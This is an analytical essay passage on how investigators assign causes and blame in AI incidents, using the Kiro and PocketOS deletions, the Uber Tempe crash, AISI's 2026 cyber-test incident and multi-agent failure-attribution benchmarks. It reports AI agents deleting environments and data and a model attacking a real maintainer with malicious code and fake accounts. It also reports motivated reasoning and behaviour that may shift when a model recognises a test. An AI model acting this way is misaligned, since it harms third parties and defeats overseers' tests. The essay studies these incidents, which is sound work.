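The positions are easiest to compare in a case where accurate models give different results. Suppose again that an engineer would have deleted the Cost Explorer environment if Kiro had not. The full equations were *H* = 1 − *D* and *O* = min(*P*, max(*D*, *H*)), where *D* is Kiro's command, *H* is the engineer's command, *P* is the permission and *O* is the outage. Without *H*, the model shortens to *O* = *P*. Both models correctly predict what would happen if Kiro sent no command.

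| Position | Did Kiro's command cause the outage? |
|---|---|
| Halpern and Hitchcock | Yes in the full model and no in the short one, so whoever uses the short one must defend leaving out the engineer |
| Evident Mediation | Yes, because any model with a variable for the command must also include the engineer |
| One accurate model is enough | Yes, because of the full model |
| All accurate models must agree | No, unless a further rule excludes the short model |
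| Gallow | Yes if the command was a deviant event, but no if it was a normal one |
| Causal relativism | Yes if it was possible that nobody would delete the environment, but no if either Kiro or the engineer had to |
| Halpern and Pass | Yes if the analyst may hold fixed that the engineer deleted nothing |

Gallow's answer would let Amazon defend the command as normal, because deleting and rebuilding an environment is an ordinary operation. Since the outage would have happened without the command, the command would not be a cause even if Gallow counted every but-for dependence. Amazon's critics would say that deleting a *working* environment is hardly normal. Both sides would accept the same equations but disagree about how a coding agent ought to behave.

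Evident Mediation gives the firmest answer, and I see no good reason for an investigator to reject it here. The engineer's readiness to act is the kind of fact that the short model leaves out. But the rule applies only to models with a variable for Kiro's command, so Amazon can still take the command as given and study the permission alone, provided it does not rule out the command as a cause.

### Does anything go?

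Even if the choice of variables can change the causes, a company cannot pick any culprit it likes and build a model to match, because most such models would be false. Once we have chosen the variables and the alternatives, what would really have happened determines the equations. To deny that Kiro's command mattered, Amazon could use a model that includes the command but has the equation *O* = *P*. That model would be wrong unless someone else would have deleted the environment if Kiro had not, and nobody has reported any evidence of that.

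More generally, if PocketOS would not have lost its data had the agent not sent the command, then every accurate model with variables for the command and the loss must imply this, as long as the models use the same values and consider the same possibilities. The command is therefore a but-for cause in all of them, regardless of what else they include. Gallow likewise notes that this kind of dependence is model-invariant. If Crane's account is right, the same holds for all four factors in the PocketOS model. Anysphere could build an accurate model that leaves out the agent's command, but not one that includes the command without making it a but-for cause of the loss.

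Two accurate models that include the same event can differ on whether it caused the outcome when there is a backup or a second sufficient cause, because the outcome then doesn't depend on that event alone. They can also differ if they compare the event with different alternatives, as with the speeding car. In other cases, the modeler's main freedom is to leave an event out. This matters a great deal for blame, because a model can't be used to blame a company if it has no variable for the company's conduct.

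The remedy for an omitted variable is to add it and show that the outcome depended on it. An inquiry could let every party propose variables, and reject a proposal only if someone shows that its equation is false or that it breaks a rule such as distinctness. For PocketOS, the model would then include both the stored key and Railway's missing confirmation prompt. Crane could still argue that storing the key was a forgivable mistake, but he could not keep it off the list of causes.

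## What do investigators of AI incidents count as possible causes?

Investigators usually start with a method, a mandate and whatever records survive, not with variables proposed by every party. These starting points narrow the list of possible causes before anyone weighs the evidence. The 2018 crash of an Uber test car is a useful first example because a public agency investigated it in detail and other researchers then reanalysed it with eight different methods.

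### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted to drive itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

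The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s), and tracked her until the crash. It never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict where she was going. Uber's design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software registered a hazard 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. By then even hard braking could not avoid a collision, and in such cases the design left emergency braking to the operator. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The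 car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Several changes would probably have saved the woman's life. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At 45 mph, a car covers about 113 metres in the 5.6 seconds between the first detection and the impact. It needs about 49 metres to stop, assuming the same one-second reaction and 7 m/s² braking as the invented car in the speeding example. A correct prediction even two seconds after the first detection would therefore have left enough room. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with those systems on and 20 variations in how the woman moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

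Let *O* = 1 if the operator looks away, *S* = 1 if the software fails to predict the woman's path, *V* = 1 if Volvo's systems are off, *P* = 1 if she crosses there, and *Y* = 1 if she dies. Roughly, then,

*Y* = min(*O*, *S*, *V*, *P*),

and all four factors are but-for causes, as in the PocketOS model. The NTSB, however, has to name a "probable cause", and it may add contributing factors. It divided the factors as follows:

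| Factor | Place in the NTSB's conclusions |
|---|---|
| The operator failed to monitor the road because of her phone | Probable cause |
| Uber's weak risk assessment, oversight of operators and measures against complacency | Contributing |
| The woman, impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk | Contributing |
| Arizona's transport department oversaw testing insufficiently | Contributing |
| The software could not classify the woman or predict her path | Findings only |
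| Uber switched off Volvo's safety systems | Findings only |

The NTSB's statement of cause omits the software's errors. The NTSB reasoned that the system was still in development, "with associated limitations and expectations of failure", so the danger depended on the safeguards around it. This reasoning relies on what is normal, since people expect a prototype to sometimes misclassify objects but expect its operator to do her job instead of watching her phone.

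But the NTSB also calls her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. If "normal" means common, her lapse was about as normal as the software's error, and both are background conditions rather than causes. Her lapse was abnormal only by the standard of what operators ought to do. The NTSB seems to judge the software by what prototypes usually do and the operator by what her job required. This is defensible, because Uber employed her to catch the software's mistakes, and the NTSB does count Uber's failure to guard against complacency as a contributing factor. But if the NTSB had applied one standard to both, it could easily have listed the causes in a different order.

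The agency does not treat the list as a finding of fault. Its regulations exclude questions of rights and liabilities from its investigations, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages from the accident.

### Eight methods for one crash

The NTSB's list goes well beyond the car, but other methods of investigation would have produced shorter or differently arranged lists. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight methods to the Tempe crash, as part of a project on setting up a road collision investigation branch in the UK. The methods differ in the factors they direct an analyst to look for:

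| Method | How it represents an accident | What it draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| Fault Tree Analysis, Bow-Tie | A tree of conditions | Faulty components and human error |
| STEP | A timeline for each participant | Actions and decisions in order |
| HFACS | A set of categories | Human errors and the conditions behind them |
| FRAM, EAST-BL | A network of functions or tasks | Interactions between parts of the system |
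| STAMP-CAST | A hierarchy of controls | Failures of control at every level, up to government |
| AcciMap | A map with six levels | Decisions and conditions from equipment up to government policy |

A fault tree is the closest of these to a causal model, because it joins conditions with AND and OR gates, which work like the minimum and the maximum. An analyst who used one for Tempe might start from the collision and find the software's misclassification, the disabled Volvo systems and the distracted operator. The analyst could also add Arizona's transport department. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that any analyst can include any level, but they compared the methods by what each explicitly guides people to include. By that test, only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST cover all six levels.

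The researchers recommended AcciMap and a companion chart, the Actor Map. AcciMap also covered six of seven principles of accident causation, more than any other method. It misses an organisation's gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice, because a static map cannot show change over time. The score is less impressive than it sounds because the principles come from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and the researchers concede that the result is perhaps no surprise. They also rated the methods' practical merits themselves. In their favour, one of them, Stanton, helped to create a rival method, EAST-BL, and did not recommend it.

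AcciMap's more important weakness for the choice of variables is that it lacks a ready-made list of categories like the one in HFACS, so two analysts may well draw different maps of the same crash. The researchers raise this as a concern about reliability. AcciMap admits the most factors but gives analysts the least help in deciding which to include. Its lines also record only that one factor influenced another. A line from Arizona's weak oversight to the crash doesn't show whether stricter oversight would have kept this car off the road. The analyst still has to work out the effect of that intervention.

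### Where the search stops

An investigator who traces causes backwards also needs a reason to stop. In Tempe, the operator looked away because automation had made her complacent. Uber had no effective measures against complacency because its safety culture was poor, and Arizona let Uber test anyway. The investigator could go on to ask why the state had so few rules, or why Uber was in a hurry.

In *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990), Rasmussen argued that the stop rule, which decides where the search for causes ends, depends on the purpose of the analysis. Someone who wants an explanation stops at an event familiar enough to need no further explaining, someone who wants to improve a system stops at a cause with a known cure, and someone who wants to allocate responsibility stops at a person who made an error while in control of their own actions. Rasmussen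 thought the last rule unfortunate because it draws attention to people close to the accident, who may have had little control over it.

The NTSB's report contains two of these stopping points. The probable cause is an error by the person nearest the crash, the operator, who had been looking at a phone. But the agency sent its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, NHTSA and an association of state motor vehicle departments, and none to the operator. NHTSA is not listed among the contributing factors. Someone who read only the recommendations would think that these four organisations had caused the crash and that the operator had not.

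Investigators often take their rule for when to stop looking for causes from a manual. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight investigation manuals on their assumptions about how accidents happen, the factors they covered and how they organised the work. All eight were based on the assumption that accidents result from chains of causes, sometimes several combined. They generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The study concludes that the causes investigators find reflect their manual's assumptions, and that these causes then typically become the list of things to fix.

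When the same group interviewed 22 Swedish investigators for *What You Find Is Not Always What You Fix* (2010), they found that many stop at "preventable causes", those with a remedy already available. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it makes the causes investigators list depend on the remedies available. Amazon's account of the Cost Explorer outage fits this pattern, since it ended at the access controls, which were easier to fix than the agent.

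### Factors inside and around the agent

Manuals for aircraft and factories barely cover prompts or training data, so researchers have begun to write frameworks for investigating AI incidents. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan borrow from system safety and sort possible causes into three groups. System factors, such as dangerous material in the training data, come from how companies built the agent. Contextual factors come from the situation in which the agent worked. One example is a prompt injection, an instruction that somebody hides in text the agent will read. Cognitive factors are faults in how the agent processed its task, such as misunderstanding a request.

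The framework would divide the single variable *A*, the agent's command in the PocketOS case, into several. Claude's training and Cursor's guardrails are system factors. The mismatched credentials and the token in an unrelated file are contextual factors. If the agent misjudged what the deletion would affect, that is a cognitive factor. This division changes who can be blamed, because the system factors can be traced to Anthropic and Anysphere and the token to PocketOS, while *A* alone can be traced only to "the agent".

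However, all three groups centre on the agent. They have no obvious place for the decision to keep backups in the same volume as the data, or for a manager's target for how often employees use AI. An investigator could call these contextual, but the framework does not prompt anyone to look for them, as AcciMap would. It is more useful for finding out why an agent sent a command than why the command did so much damage.

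### "Directly or indirectly"

An authority or company has to classify an event as an AI incident before anyone investigates it as one. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including death, serious damage to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD's definition uses the same phrase but also covers harm from the development or use of AI systems, so a system that worked as its makers intended can still be part of an incident.

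The words "or indirectly" matter because whether one thing affects another directly depends on the variables in the model. For example, the engineer at Amazon followed an AI tool's bad advice. In a model with variables only for the advice and the failure, the advice affects the failure directly. If the model also includes what the engineer did, the effect is indirect. If the definitions covered only direct effects, a company could remove an event from the register by adding a person to the causal chain, but they also cover indirect effects, so a longer chain makes no difference.

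However, the wording doesn't limit how indirect the link can be. Almost any AI system that shaped an employee's decision could be said to have led indirectly to what followed, and a regulator who collects every such case will learn little from them. The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems sets a partial limit. A provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The provider therefore makes the first causal judgment, and it has some reason to treat its own system's output as a background condition rather than a cause.

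### What the records allow

Investigators can't examine a factor that left no trace, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep logs of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and make these records available to investigators. Public incident reports usually leave out the most useful material, such as the agent's written reasoning, because it may be sensitive.

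Even a company with good records can miss an incident if it doesn't search all of them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts for tests with possible internet access, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious. The AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the record of the fourth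 incident would probably have been lost before anyone looked for it.

The AI Act also protects the system itself as evidence. A provider must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Logs record only what happened, but investigators who have the same model and a good record of its situation can sometimes rerun the event with one thing changed.

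### Replaying a test that went wrong

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, investigated one of its own tests after it went wrong. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI models could attack a simulated network. The models had access to the real internet, and the cyber safeguards that normally restrict them were off. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

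During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This suggests a simple explanation, that the model mistook a real person for a simulated one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

When the record of an agent's work grows too long for the model, the software routinely replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real, and left the task and the rest of the summary unchanged. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it a direct question about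 the maintainer. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of any actions the model attempted.

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Added up to 16 clarifications | Mythos 5 kept attacking as often as before, including in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications |
| Added the 16 clarifications and an explicit instruction not to attack | Mythos 5 kept attacking in 3 of 25 runs |
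| Added clarifications, but asked a question instead of resuming the task | From about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope |
| Gave the same summaries to Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model | Opus 5.5 never continued the attack |

The first row is strong evidence against the simple explanation that the attack continued because the model lacked facts about the maintainer. The attack continued even when the model was given those facts. The third row shows that the model could use them, since they changed its answers. Investigators who had only questioned the model would have reached the wrong conclusion about what it would do.

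The researchers propose instead that Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave reasons that did not support its answer. For example, it treated a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human developers keep such files. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 gave such reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. On this account, a tendency to favour whatever allowed the model to complete its task caused both the false claim about the maintainer and the attack, so correcting the claim would not affect the attack.

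This explanation fits the results better, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. The researchers could change the information given to the model, but they could not change the tendency itself or set the model's beliefs directly. A model that has read 16 clarifications may still reason its way around them, as Mythos 5 sometimes did. Much of the evidence about the model's reasoning comes from what it wrote, which may not reflect the process that produced its actions.

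### The missing instruction

The second row of the table concerns AISI's own conduct. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to avoid such behaviour. Let *F* = 1 if the summary contains the clarifications, *B* = 1 if it contains the ban, and *Y* = 1 if the model continues the attack. In July, *F* = 0, *B* = 0 and *Y* = 1. Setting *F* alone to 1 left *Y* at 1 in every run. Setting both *F* and *B* to 1 changed *Y* to 0 in 22 of 25 runs.

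One could conclude, with a probability of about 0.88, that the absence of the ban and the clarifications together made the difference. But the researchers added the ban to the clarifications, so the result doesn't show whether the ban would have worked alone. The missing ban was a cause by itself if it would have, but a joint cause with the missing clarifications if it needed them too. A ban in the original instructions would also be a different intervention from one in a summary halfway through, and the researchers note that limits on a task usually belong in the instructions.

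If the missing ban was a but-for cause, whether it reflects badly on AISI depends on what a careful tester should have expected in July. Few employers tell a security consultant not to defraud strangers, and it was reasonable to hope that a model with alignment training would not need to be told either. Testers who leave out the instruction after this incident will have a weaker excuse, because the incident helped create a norm of including it.

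### What stayed fixed

The replays began with the malicious code ready to submit, so they treat everything that led the model to that point as background, including its failure to solve the task by permitted means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some of AISI's tasks contained an error that put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Cyber Daily reports AISI's view that tasks without an apparent solution pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions. Testing whether the error was a cause would require correcting the task and running it again from the beginning.

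The experiment's starting point may also affect whether ignorance about the maintainer counts as a cause. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the two organisations' findings, recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. If so, learning that the maintainer was real might have made a difference an hour earlier, even though it made none when the researchers supplied that fact. In that case, the experiment supports the claim that ignorance did not cause the model to *continue* the attack from that point, but not the broader claim that ignorance did not cause the attack.

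The researchers also had to define "continue". They sorted the model's conduct into five categories, then merged these into two. An attack counted as continuing if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. This definition is reasonable for measuring how a model behaves, but an inquiry into harm would probably separate preparation from completion. Models counted as not continuing typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

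Every replay, including those with no added clarifications, also differed from the original run in the wording of the summary. The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly implied that the people and surroundings were simulated, and the researchers replaced them with neutral words. Mythos 5 still attacked, so those words in the summary were not needed for the attack to continue. But the model had already chosen its target and method by the time of the summary, and the words may have influenced those earlier choices.

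### Better training or better detection of tests?

Anthropic assessed the same incident separately in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, the same day as AISI's report. It covers the nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations, including the worst run. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models compared and that newer ones behaved much better. They differed over why the newer models behaved better. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the models recognised they were being tested and behaved well for that reason.

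AISI's further experiments show why this is hard to settle. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5.5 therefore changes at least two properties, the model's training against such conduct and its tendency to notice that it is being tested. The comparison shows that the choice of model made a difference in the simulations, but finding out which of the two properties was responsible would require varying one while holding the other fixed.

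AISI lacks detailed information about how Anthropic trained the models, so its researchers have to treat training as part of the context rather than as a variable. They acknowledge this gap and describe their account of how training might reward convenient conclusions as a hypothesis. Anthropic can treat training as a variable, but it sells the models and benefits from the conclusion that its training has improved. METR is due to review the incident independently and is receiving the transcripts and related access.

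AISI deliberately limited its October report to the model's alignment, so the variables do not include the institute's own choices, which it has addressed elsewhere. The Record reports that in August the institute accepted that the design of its evaluation had partly enabled the behaviour, and AISI (2026) states in its October summary that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise names a failure of operational security alongside two problems of alignment. Someone who read only the October experiments could still think that the model was the only possible cause.

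Internet access was a but-for cause, and no replay is needed to show this, because Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer without it. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. This change works for any model, whatever the reason for its conduct, so it is an obvious point for someone improving a test to stop investigating. But a company still wouldn't know what to expect from the same model in ordinary use, where an agent often needs the internet to do its job.

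## What do tools that name the faulty AI agent assume?

Replaying an incident as AISI did takes specialists and time, and few AI agent failures are serious enough to justify it. Developers would rather have software that reads the log of a failed run and identifies the agent and step at fault. Researchers call this task failure attribution and study it mainly in teams of language-model agents, where one agent might plan the work, another search the web and a third check the answer. When the agents come from different companies, identifying the faulty agent also identifies the company it came from.

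Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition and built a benchmark for it, Who&When. They treat a run as a series of steps, with exactly one agent acting at each step. Let *τ* be the run as it happened, and let *Z*(*τ*) = 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*, and let *τ*′ be the run that would have resulted if the agent had acted correctly at that step. The mistake is a decisive error if

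*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0,

which means that correcting it would have turned failure into success. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure, and the agent that made it is the "failure-responsible agent".

### What the formula leaves open

The formula is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties, so it depends on the same choices as any other causal model. Each turn gets one variable with two values, the actual action and the correct one. If an agent runs a search, misreads the result and draws a bad conclusion in a single turn, that counts as one mistake. The number of turns depends on how the log was designed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Who&When's logs for one team, Magentic-One, are almost 80 steps long, although its runs involved only about 29 calls to a language model on average.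 The logs split the choice of which agent acts next into several steps.

The formula doesn't specify the correct action either. If "correct" meant the best possible action, the first agent could have given the right answer, so its first step would almost always be decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by considering only actions that someone has already judged to be mistakes, which means that a judgment about how the agent should have behaved comes before the causal test.

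It is also unclear what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which suggests that correcting one mistake also repairs any later ones. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the run continue from the corrected step. Suppose a run contains two unrelated mistakes, each enough to make it fail. The first mistake is decisive if correcting it also repairs the second. But if the run just continues, correcting either mistake leaves the other in place, so this overdetermined failure has no decisive error. For such runs, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, name the step whose correction would reduce the failure most, which requires some way to measure partial failure.

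Finally, only an agent's turn can be a decisive error. The agents' tools, the prompts that define their roles and the people who put the team together are all treated as context. But Chen and colleagues found that many failures came from the design of the whole system, so even correcting a step might not save the run. When they tested suspected steps by rerunning them with a correction, they checked only whether the next three steps improved, not whether the run succeeded. Their test can therefore show that a step went wrong, but not that it was decisive.

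### A planner, a coder and a checker

Suppose a company asks a team of three agents to write a program that sends invoices through a payment service. At step 1, the planner gives the coder outdated instructions for calling the service. At step 2, the coder writes the program from those instructions. At step 3, the checker approves the program, which fails when the company first runs it.

Let *P* = 1 if the planner passes on the outdated interface, *W* = 1 if the program uses it, *V* = 1 if the checker approves the program and *F* = 1 if the run fails. Assume that the coder uses whatever interface the planner describes, and that if the checker rejected the program, the coder would look up the current interface and fix it. Then

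*W* = *P*

*F* = min(*W*, *V*).

All four variables had the value 1. Setting any one of *P*, *W* or *V* to 0 makes *F* equal to 0, with *P* acting through *W*. All three agents' actions are therefore but-for causes, each with degree of responsibility 1, so the choice of a single culprit depends entirely on the tie-break.

The planner is the culprit under the earliest-error rule. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If an agent makes a mistake that a later agent is supposed to catch, the run is still recoverable until the later agent misses it. The checker is the culprit under this rule, because it had the last chance to stop the failure. But that depends on what a correct check would have achieved. If a rejection would only have ended the run without a working program, *F* would still have been 1, and the checker's approval would not be a cause.

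Wang and colleagues' method could even single out the coder. To test a step, they correct it and every step before it, keep the original later steps, and have a language model estimate how the run would end. If they correct only the planner's step, the original program still uses the outdated interface and the run fails. The result changes when they also correct the coder's step.

Now suppose the planner found the interface in the company's document index, which still contained the old version. Let *D* = 1 if the index returns the old version, with *P* = *D*. Setting *D* to 0 makes the run succeed, so the state of the index is a but-for cause that precedes the planner's message. The planner also seems less at fault once *D* is included, because it accurately passed on what it found. If passing it on was not a mistake, the planner's message can't be the decisive error, even in a model that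 leaves out the index.

| How the investigator proceeds | Who is at fault |
|---|---|
| Chooses the earliest decisive error | The planner |
| Corrects the steps in order but keeps the original later steps | The coder |
| Chooses the last missed chance to prevent the failure | The checker |
| Adds the document index and chooses the earliest error | Whoever maintains the index |

The earliest-error rule makes sense for debugging, because if the planner gets the interface right, nobody has to repair anything later. As a rule for blame, it lets checkers off too easily. A checker can only miss a mistake someone else has already made, so the tie-break will nearly always select the earlier mistake. Du and Chen looked for this pattern in Who&When and found that in 58.7 percent of the logs, an agent whose name suggested a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error and was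 not the labelled culprit. The latest-chance rule has the opposite fault, since a careless planner can escape blame whenever the team has a checker. A company would therefore prefer the earliest-error rule if it supplied only checkers and the latest-chance rule if it supplied only planners.

### What the accuracy scores measure

Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 teams of agents. People designed the five agents of one team, Magentic-One, by hand, and a program called CaptainAgent assembled the other teams. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs and labelling the agent and step at fault. The formula requires the earliest decisive error, but Zhang and colleagues also describe the experts' task as selecting the "most severe" mistakes, which may not be the earliest.

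In 2025, the best methods named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent. The two figures come from different methods. For the first, GPT-4o read the whole log at once, and for the second, it read one step at a time until it found a mistake. More recent methods do much better, as the scores of EMFA, Liao and colleagues' 2026 method, show. All the scores below are for methods that did not know the correct answer to the task:

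| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent teams: agent | CaptainAgent teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-4o reading the whole log (2025) | 53% | 4% | 51% | 14% |
| GPT-4o reading step by step (2025) | 33% | 9% | 26% | 15% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o (2026) | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

EMFA uses the same language model as the 2025 methods, so its gains come from how it uses the model. It traces how errors spread from step to step, looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress, and selects up to four candidates. The language model then judges whether correcting each candidate would have saved the run. If more than one correction would have, EMFA applies what Liao and colleagues call "responsibility-boundary principles", which separate, for example, the agent that wrote a plan from the agent that carries it out.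 These principles are norms about who should answer for what. Some of EMFA's gain may therefore come from principles that match the annotators' ideas about responsibility, not from better predictions of what a correction would have done.

The labels also determine which of a tool's answers count as mistakes. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that several tools often made mistakes about agents that check answers or retrieve information late in a run. They explain that an earlier mistake often first becomes visible at these agents' steps, so a tool takes the symptom for the cause. This plausibly explains many errors, but in a case like the outdated interface, a tool that named the checker would be wrong by the rule behind Who&When and right by Chen and colleagues' rule.

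Many logs also omit information that the tools need. Who&When records what each agent produced but not the full prompt and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 percent of Who&When's cases, a developer could not reliably find the fault from the log. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, includes the agents' inputs for 220 failed runs. One method named the right agent in 66 percent of these runs and the right step in 30 percent. Without the inputs and a description of the system, its scores fell to 54 and 17 percent. In the invoice example, a log of outputs would show the planner describing an outdated interface, but not whether the index had returned the old version or the planner had misread the current one.

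### Why do experts disagree?

Benchmarks like Who&When assume that each failure has one right label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tested this assumption by having three experts independently examine 289 logs from 121 configurations of agents. The experts marked each step that had helped cause the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should ideally have done. They often disagreed, in up to about 60 percent of cases for some pairs of experts. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16 percent were marked by all three, and 56 percent were marked by just one.

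The experts all worked from the same log, already divided into steps, so they used the same variables, unlike a traffic engineer and a psychologist. But they also had to choose an alternative to contrast with each action, and their choices differed because they disagreed about what the agents should have done. In one example, the agents could either search the web or write code. An expert who thought they should search first would see the early use of code as a mistake, while another would accept it and look for the fault in a later step.

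Another possible reason is that the experts could mark any number of steps. In the invoice example, someone who marks every but-for cause will mark three steps, while someone looking for the main cause will mark one. They will disagree about two of the three steps even if they agree on what correcting each step would have done.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from mistakes. The logs are long, and the Who&When annotators were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. In and colleagues kept each expert's marks and ranked the steps by how many experts chose them. This preserves reasonable differences of opinion, but also any oversights an expert might have corrected after discussion.

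TraceElephant's three annotators had the agents' inputs and a shared rule about recoverable mistakes. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on agents and 0.64 on steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. These scores can't be compared with In and colleagues' percentages, because TraceElephant's annotators had to choose a single step. But the scores suggest that people can agree fairly well once someone has settled the rule. The annotators later discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, though other labels may still have been defensible.

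Researchers could separate error from the other explanations by rerunning the tasks. The data In and colleagues collected already include each expert's description of the ideal action, and TraceElephant's runs come with software for restarting them partway through. If each of two experts' corrections makes a run succeed on its own, both found a but-for cause and disagree only about which to name. If the run keeps failing after one expert's correction, that expert was probably wrong about what the correction would do, or another fault was enough to cause the failure on its own. Each correction would need several reruns because agents don't always act the same way twice.

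In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at failure attribution than earlier benchmarks suggested. They ran each model three times, combined its answers into a ranking, and compared that with the experts' ranking, with 1 being a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's logs, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on automatically assembled teams, where guessing scored 0.31. These results are good evidence that the models find steps that experts also consider faulty, but weaker evidence that the old benchmarks caused the earlier low scores, because models get credit for any step that even one expert marked, and most of them are newer than GPT-4o.

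### How Audita grades responsibility

Du and Chen's auditing system, Audita, starts with a better record of the messages between agents and does not have to name a single culprit. Each message carries its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it is based on, and a statement of the effect it should have. The system seals messages in batches, so altering or deleting one later leaves evidence.

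Audita then builds a causal model in which each message is a variable. It also adds a variable for each required act that nobody performed, such as a supervisor's failure to order a robot to stop. It identifies the required acts from duties that someone registered for the agents beforehand. This is close to McGrath's view that the neighbour's failure to water the flowers is a cause only if she was supposed to water them. Here, though, the norm determines which omissions get a variable, so Audita can't identify a missing safeguard as a cause if nobody required it.

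Next, the system removes any command that did not take effect or whose effect did not contribute to the harm. It applies the modified Halpern-Pearl test to the remaining messages and omissions and assigns each a degree of responsibility. Audita then reruns the incident without each supposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount. An exact rerun requires control over the models and software. If an agent uses a model that another company hosts, Audita can only repeat the run many times and estimate the difference in risk.

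Audita's last test checks whether an agent broke one of its registered duties, using only the agent's own messages and omissions and the information it had received. Audita classifies an agent as culpable only if it both broke a duty and was a cause of the harm. In the invoice example, the planner, coder and checker would each get a degree of 1. A planner that faithfully passed on what it found in the index would have broken no duty, so Audita would label it a "conduit". The checker would be culpable if it had a registered duty to test programs against the current interface.

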